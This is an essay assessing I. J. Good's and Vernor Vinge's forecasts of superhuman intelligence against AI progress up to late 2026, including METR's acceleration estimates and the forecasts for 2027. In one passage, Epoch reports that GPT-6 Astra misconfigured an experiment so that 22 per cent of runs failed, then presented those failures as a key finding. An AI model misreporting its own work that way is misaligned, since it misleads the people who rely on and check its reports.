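In March 2008 Vinge told an interviewer that progress towards the Singularity had gone along "without too many great surprises". Orban (2024) published the conversation after Vinge's death, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Three months after the interview, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted an issue to the Singularity. Vinge wrote in that issue, in *Signs of the Singularity* (2008), that he had said in 1993 he would be surprised if the event had not happened by 2030. He stood by this, "assuming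 we avoid showstopping catastrophes".

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had criticised the use of extrapolation to argue for the Singularity. Vinge agreed that using trends for outright forecasting was "asking for embarrassment", but thought that two trends at least raised the possibility. These were life's very long tendency towards greater complexity, which people had continued by making tools for thinking, and the improvement of computer hardware. He expected Moore's law to continue for some time if demand for better machines lasted, which it would as long as programmers could exploit them. The trend in life's complexity can't date anything to within a few decades, so any support for 2030 still had to come from hardware.

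Vinge's most useful sign came from Hanson, who had compared the boundary between human and machine work to a shoreline. Tasks that only people could do had once formed a continent, but by the end of the 1900s, rising machine ability had reduced it to an archipelago. Vinge suggested asking whether any of the remaining islands was safe. People can check this one task at a time without first defining intelligence. But the number of tasks left doesn't give a date, since machines could take longer to master the last few than all the others.

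Other signs depended on the route to superhuman intelligence. For intelligence amplification, he pointed to displays worn in front of the eyes that combine internet search with mathematical tools and might give the user "a kind of synthetic intuition". For biological enhancement, he expected that drugs for intellect might soon cause more trouble than drugs for athletes. If people, networks and databases together became a superhuman being, there might be no explicit evidence of it, and people could argue about whether the Singularity had happened. He thought the Singularity would be harder to deny if networks of embedded processors became superhuman, because everyday life would feel strange.

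A hard takeoff would make all these signs less useful. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage in which researchers try variations on a general theory until one experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. Vinge argues there only that a hard takeoff was possible, though Gizmodo took him to mean that it was probable.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in the same issue, strongly suspected that truly artificial intelligence would not arrive before 2030. He expected gradual improvement over a long period rather than a single event. Brooks listed four abilities a general AI would need, including the object recognition of a two-year-old and the language of a four-year-old, and thought they might take ten years or a hundred to achieve. Vinge's window could be met only if they arrived toward the short end of that range, or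 if a route that did not involve a separate AI succeeded.

### Later restatements, 2009 to 2011

Vinge repeated the forecast at least four more times. In April 2009 he told an interviewer that he would "personally be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030", according to Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009). McCauley's *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009) quotes him that October as saying that things were "on track", although pure AI had been "in eclipse". He amended his timeline to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war.

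In July 2010 Vinge told a conference on applications of AI that he still held to the same schedule (Vinge 2010). Hardware still seemed to him to be on the path Moravec had described. By Moravec's estimate the largest computers now matched a brain, so insufficient hardware was no longer an excuse for the lack of human-equivalent machines, and the remaining problem was mostly software. Vinge expected AI researchers to achieve everything the optimists had hoped for, and said that if they didn't, the problems left over would be "revelations in themselves".

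Vinge's latest dated restatement seems to be from August 2011, when he told Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, that barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war, he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030. The last dated item on his list of talks and essays is from 2013. He died on 20 March 2024, nearly seven years before the end of his forecast period, as Locus reported in *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

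Vinge kept to 2030 in all his dated statements from 2003 to 2011. However, a commenter on *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "Technological Singularity"* (2024), an online post about his death, remembered Vinge's timelines slipping "a bit" between 1993 and 2005. Vinge may have been less certain in conversation, but his dated statements are better evidence than a memory recalled nearly twenty years later.

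### Whether Vinge changed his forecast

Vinge did not change his dates, and his window narrowed only because its early years passed. He had little reason to revise the dates. The illustrative figures given earlier for his 1993 forecast put the chance of the event by the end of 2030 at 90 per cent. If the 70 per cent for 2005 to 2023 was spread evenly, that chance should have fallen only to about 86 per cent by the end of 2010, when the event had still not happened.

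The exception for catastrophes is a real change to the forecast. Suppose Vinge gave the Singularity a 90 per cent chance by 2030 if no catastrophe stopped it, and put the chance of such a catastrophe at 20 per cent. The overall chance would then be 72 per cent. He may have taken this exception for granted in 1993, as he had in his 1983 column, but readers of the original forecast could not have known that.

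His other phrase, "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome", is a much weaker claim than "I'd be surprised", so he should be judged by the stronger one. Someone could use the weaker phrase while giving catastrophe a 40 per cent chance, the Singularity 30 per cent, a levelling off 20 per cent and anything else 10 per cent. That person would expect a Singularity in only half of the cases without a catastrophe, and could hardly be surprised if none came.

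Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his best guess from 1978 to about 1994. Vinge kept 2030 as his final year for eighteen years, so the time left fell from thirty-seven years to nineteen, as expected if he was not just repeating "thirty years". But a twenty-five-year window is much easier to keep than a single year. If Good had said in 1962 that he would be surprised by an arrival before 1975 or after 2000, he could have changed his best guess to 1994 without changing that forecast. Vinge never gave a most likely year, so his best guess could have moved from 2015 to 2028 without anyone noticing.

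## How the forecasts have fared, up to December 2026

All four of Good's forecast dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine, while Vinge's window has a little over four years left. This table lists their dated claims about the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the status of each on 5 December 2026.

| Year made | Forecaster | Date or window | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
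| 1959 | Good | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | A "really useful" artificial brain, if one comes within 100 years | Expired unfulfilled |
| 1959 | Good | By the end of 2058 | The same, "odds on" | Open |
| 1962 | Good | 1978 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | Expired unfulfilled |
| 1965 | Good | By the end of 2000 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Expired unfulfilled |
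| 1970 | Good | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | An ultraintelligent machine | Expired unfulfilled |
| 1993 | Vinge | Within thirty years, by 2023 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Expired unfulfilled |
| 1993, repeated until 2011 | Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence, with surprise if it came earlier or later | Nothing came before 2005; open until the end of 2030 |
| 1996 | Vinge | Within thirty years, by 2026 | Computers with superhuman power | Runs out in 2026 |

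The only part of Good's forecasts still open is the hundred-year limit he set as a condition on his 1959 range. If somebody builds the machine in 2027, the range will have ended thirty-eight years too early. If nobody has built it by the end of 2058, the condition will have failed and the range will go untested. Good expected a really useful artificial brain to set off an explosion almost at once. Today's large neural networks have not done that, though a generous reader might count them as such brains, arriving more than forty years after his central date.

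Vinge's abstract is harder to judge than his main text, because in it he predicted only that "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023. Someone could argue in 2030 that the computers of 2023 were powerful enough and that people hadn't worked out how to use them.

### What one missed forecast proves

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simpler way of scoring forecasts than Good's logarithms. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Good gave no figure in 1965, but if "more probable than not" meant 60 per cent, his score is

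(0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

A forecast of 10 per cent would have scored 0.01, one of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, and one of 90 per cent would have scored 0.81.

A score of 0.36 is worse than that of someone who always says 50 per cent, but it is weak evidence about Good's judgement. A perfectly calibrated forecaster also gets 0.36 on four out of every ten claims made at 60 per cent. Suppose we think it equally likely that Good was calibrated or so overconfident that only 20 per cent of such claims came true. The calibrated forecaster misses 40 per cent of the time and the overconfident one 80 per cent, so a miss doubles the odds that he was overconfident, raising the probability from 50 to 67 per cent.

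Four independent misses would multiply the odds by sixteen and bring the same person to 94 per cent. But Good's four misses all follow from the fact that nobody had built the machine by the end of 2004. If he had given each date a 60 per cent chance, and the four were independent, they would all have failed only 2.6 per cent of the time. But a machine built by 1978 would also have existed in 1989, 2000 and 2004, so all four could fail together as often as 40 per cent of the time. The forecasts also share the same neuron counts and the hope that a large network would organise itself. *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, leaves out repeated predictions by the same person to avoid giving a few people too much weight.

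Good also had no chance to learn from his mistakes. He published his last predicted date in 1970, two years before the earliest range he had forecast began. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) names feedback as one of the most important conditions for good expert judgement, and people who predict the arrival of AI get almost none.

### How the datasets coded Good and Vinge

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If a forecaster gave a year a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, he used it unadjusted, because the list had about as many predictions of AI slightly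 below human level.

These rules reduce Vinge's window to 2017, a year he never named. Anyone who relied on that figure would have judged his forecast wrong at the start of 2018, with thirteen years of the window left. The rules distort wider ranges more. Muehlhauser quotes a 1977 article in which John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, expected it to take "five to 500 years", a range with its midpoint in 2229.

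Good's 1965 forecast poses a different problem because its deadline is ambiguous. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that phrases such as "during this century" required a judgement call, since they could mean a range or an end date. Good's phrase gives 2000 if read as an end date, and about 1982, the midpoint, if read as a range starting in 1965.

These choices affect one of the paper's main findings, that predictions cluster between 16 and 25 years ahead. The paper counts 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions in that range. The midpoint rule places Vinge's 1993 forecast there too, by dating it to 2017, 24 years ahead, although his window ran from 12 to 37 years ahead. Good's best guesses fall in the range anyway, at 20, 16 and 24 years ahead.

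Armstrong and Sotala cite Good's 1962 forecast as an example of one based simply on the predictor's feelings. This description fits the year he gave, 1978, but fits the accompanying cost estimate less well, because he calculated that from the number of neurons.

The research project AI Impacts later corrected the collection. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the corrections cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 and moved the average date from 2040 to 2046, while the median stayed at 2030. AI Impacts (2015) also replaced the single year for each forecast with two. One is the earliest year by which the forecaster thinks AI is more likely than not, and the other is the latest year by which the forecaster thinks it is less likely than not. Using two years suits Good's and Vinge's forecasts much better. Good's 1965 sentence gives 2000 as the earliest probable year almost word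 for word. Vinge's forecast gives 2004 as the latest improbable year and 2023 or 2030 as the earliest probable one, depending on which of his sentences the coder uses, but neither code records how confident he was.

Good's forecasts may also strongly affect comparisons between early and later predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that predictions from before 1980 look more optimistic than later ones, but the dataset has only six of these early predictions, and Good alone published four dates in that period.

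Less careful lists contain more obvious errors. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists Good as predicting an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and omits his qualifier "more probable than not". The website Boys Who Cried AI marks Vinge's thirty-year forecast as having failed in 2023 and ignores his 2030 limit. It quotes the version that predicts the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, but faults him because superhuman intelligence hadn't appeared and the human era hadn't ended. Vinge wrote that the human era would end "shortly after" the means existed, without giving a year.

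### Good's premises

Good's technical premises have held up much better than his dates, though his forecast for computer speed was wrong. He said that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second by 1980. The Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and ordinary processors did not reach a billion until 2000.

Good was right that engineers would need vast numbers of units working at once. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes plans for Solstice, an American government supercomputer with 100,000 graphics processors. Each processor contains more than ten thousand arithmetic units, so Solstice would have over a billion. Good estimated that between five million and 1.5 billion units would be needed, depending on how many synapses a neuron has. Arithmetic units don't correspond to neurons or synapses, so the comparison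 is loose, but his ultraparallel machine is much closer to present practice than a single very fast processor would be.

His 1962 cost estimate also looks reasonable. American consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then, so his $500 million would be $5.5 billion today, and his range would be $550 million to $55 billion. He was pricing parts, so the best comparison is with a whole computer. If the processors in a machine like Solstice cost $30,000 each, they would come to $3 billion, which is inside the range. Training a single model can cost much less, since it uses the computer for only part of the computer's life. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and later models have cost more. But nobody has built the machine that Good was pricing, so the final cost could still be higher. His 1965 figure of $100 billion would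 be about a trillion dollars today.

Good's preferred design was a very large neural network, partly random at first, that learned through reinforcement and could use ordinary language. Modern language models fit that description surprisingly well. Engineers start them with random connection strengths, train them on enormous amounts of text and then reward good answers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Good also predicted that people would programme computers in ordinary language only when machine translation was nearly perfect. That prediction did well too, since the same models now do both.

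He got the details of learning wrong. Engineers train these networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error, rather than by the Hebbian rule behind his cell assemblies. He also wanted to give the machine limbs and senses and teach it like a child. Language models learned mainly from text that people had already written, so their learning was not limited by how fast a human teacher could talk.

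Good's premise that a mechanical brain would be of little use below a critical size fared worst. Companies have sold a long series of models that were useful well below that size, and revenue from each helped to pay for the next. This made the work easier to fund than he feared and the transition longer than he expected in 1959.

### Vinge's premises

Vinge's hardware trend held. Supercomputers first sustained 10^15 operations per second in 2008, and Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that this is enough to match a brain. In 2020 they passed Bostrom's higher estimate of 2.5 × 10^17, about midway between 2015 and 2024, the dates implied by his two growth rates. Hardware may even have reached the level set by the most pessimistic group at the 1992 workshop. That group put the gap at ten orders of magnitude, which, measured from a Cray 2, meant about 10^19 operations per second. If each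 of Solstice's processors performs 10^15 operations per second, the whole machine would reach 10^20. That figure counts low-precision arithmetic, which is adequate for neural networks but easier than the arithmetic used in supercomputer records.

Vinge feared that computer performance would level off in the early 2000s, but it didn't. Clock speeds stalled in about 2005, and engineers compensated by using more processors. The supercomputer record rose from 2.8 × 10^14 operations per second in November 2005 to 1.7 × 10^18 in November 2024, doubling every eighteen months on average. Either ordinary design software helped engineers enough to prevent a levelling off, or Vinge underestimated the engineers.

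Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked which changes to recent history would have broken Moore's law. They found hardly any, provided that technological civilisation, and perhaps the free market, survived. This supports both Vinge's use of the trend and the exception for catastrophes that he later added.

Software progressed more slowly, as he had warned. Boys Who Cried AI says of Moravec's forecast of humanlike computers by 2010 that "the hardware extrapolation held, the capability did not". If hardware reached parity in 2008, software has already lagged by eighteen years. Vinge's thirty-year forecast allowed for a lag of fifteen years at most, and his window allows for twenty-two.

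Armstrong and Sotala explain why this delay is hard to predict. They separate "grind", which needs only enough work and money, from insight, which needs new ideas. Anyone who forecasts AI from Moore's law assumes that it needs only grind, and the forecast is sound only if they show that no insight is missing. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been unsolved since 1859. Vinge never showed that AI could be built without new insights. Later progress needed both grind and insight, since engineers used far more computing power but also new designs such as the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

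Vinge had suggested watching for programmers to turn to less predictable, biological methods. They did so from about 2012, when large trained networks began to beat hand-written vision programmes. This was probably the most informative of the signs he named, because he had said beforehand what it would mean if the opposite happened.

Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs through the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. The best direct measurements came later, from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index appeared, and on 15.8 per cent by mid-2026.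 This automation is therefore real and growing fast, but it came later than Vinge expected, and agents still fail on most projects.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence of superhuman ability. OpenAI's AI proved a result on the Yang-Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, before the company had released the 1,147-page written proof. People could know that the argument was correct before most of them had a chance to follow it. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic's AI built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in thirty hours.

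GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, which OpenAI says is the highest score possible on that tier. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a player learns unfamiliar games, the model beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

The same model is less impressive at software engineering. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Testers for the newsletter Latent Space were more enthusiastic, and put Astra in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2, which replaced Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's top public model,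 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls it "jagged AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do about everything a person can, and "jagged" means that its abilities are very uneven.

AI research matters most to the explosion argument because it produces better AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

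Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80 per cent figure.

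Even so, the estimate bears on Hanson's objection that decades of better computers had not made computers improve any faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from continuing. A doubled pace is still far short of Good's intelligence explosion, and it has come from people working with AI, before any machine has surpassed people at everything.

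### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward sharply because of METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" and of "top-expert-dominating AI". The first arrives when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the authors expect the first in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that the second will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

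The authors used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each extra point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
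| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI that improves its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The six dates agree well but are not independent. Most start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so if those are too high, most of the dates are too early. The last method gives a later date if it must also match a smaller speedup in May 2026.

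The forecasters' earlier model is another reason for caution. They take METR's report to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of that by November at less than 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong, but the estimate could be wrong instead. If METR was four times as likely to report such a figure when it was true as when it was too high, Good's method of weighing evidence would raise a prior chance of 4 per cent to only 14 per cent. Someone who trusted the old model less would end up with a much higher probability.

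The group's record is mixed. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and later data raised this to 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. By November the group estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Unlike Good, the group gets frequent feedback and publishes how it responds, but its views changed considerably in those three months and could change back.

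For Vinge, the event could come up to three years after the end of 2027 and still be on time. Take an even chance that AI dominates top experts before 2028, and suppose that in each later year it has a 20 per cent chance of doing so if it hasn't already. The chance by the end of 2030 is then

1 − 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.74

This probability falls to about 50 per cent if there is also a one in three chance of a slowdown that delays the event past 2030. Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to pause or slow the work. Vinge later made an exception for catastrophes, but it doesn't cover a deliberate pause, which he thought competition would defeat. If an international agreement delayed the event to 2035, his forecast would therefore count as a miss.

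### What models still couldn't do

In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, however, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, and none met the standard for an employee on any of them. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

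An average of 65 per cent doesn't mean that a model can do 65 per cent of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. The model then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person would have to spot that mistake before the rest of the report was useful.

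But Epoch's result would look the same for quite a while even if models improved quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, models will always fail everything that remains. The number of tasks removed would then measure progress better than the number passed.

Two newer results are mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Six days later Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including biology, law and chip design, though they called it bad at software engineering. Epoch had placed the same model well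 behind Fable 5.2. Each ranking depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to have the most impact, while Epoch chose its own daily work.

### Which definitions would settle Vinge's forecast

With abilities this uneven, the answer in 2030 may depend on what people count as greater-than-human intelligence.

| Definition | Met by December 2026? | Would it settle the forecast? |
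|---|---|---|
| Better than any person at some intellectual task | Yes, long ago | No, it is far too weak |
| Better than every person at every intellectual activity | No | Yes, if met |
| Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No | Yes, if met |
| Better alone than the world's best AI researchers | No | Probably |
| The main force behind progress | Arguable | Only with an agreed measure |
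| A person and computer who are superhuman together | Arguable | No, without an agreed baseline |

Vinge can't have meant the weakest definition. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet in 2007 he said he stood by his claim that the event would not come before 2005.

A machine clearly falls short of Good's definition, which Vinge's 2007 wording closely follows, if there is even one counterexample, and Epoch's tasks provide several. But Good's definition is stricter than Vinge's 1993 wording, so a machine could fulfill Vinge's 1993 forecast without meeting it.

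Top-expert-dominating AI would satisfy Vinge's 1993 wording on almost any reading. The superhuman researcher is narrower, but it would produce the technology that matters most to an intelligence explosion, and people could observe a company handing its research over to it. However, a company might keep its human researchers for legal or safety reasons even if it would do better without them.

Vinge's requirement that the new intelligence should drive progress is the hardest to apply, but METR's figures allow a rough estimate. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI contributes 0.72, or 38 per cent of the total. If the non-AI contribution stayed the same, AI's share would pass one half when the overall pace reached about 2.4 times the old one. Measuring the share by who had the ideas, or who decided what to work on, might give a very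 different result for the same laboratory.

Teams of people and computers cause a similar difficulty. A mathematician with a 2026 model can prove things that no unaided person could. But in 1993 Vinge didn't count a person with a good workstation as superhuman, and he never said how much more the computer had to add. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AGI is here, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares the same model to a research intern.
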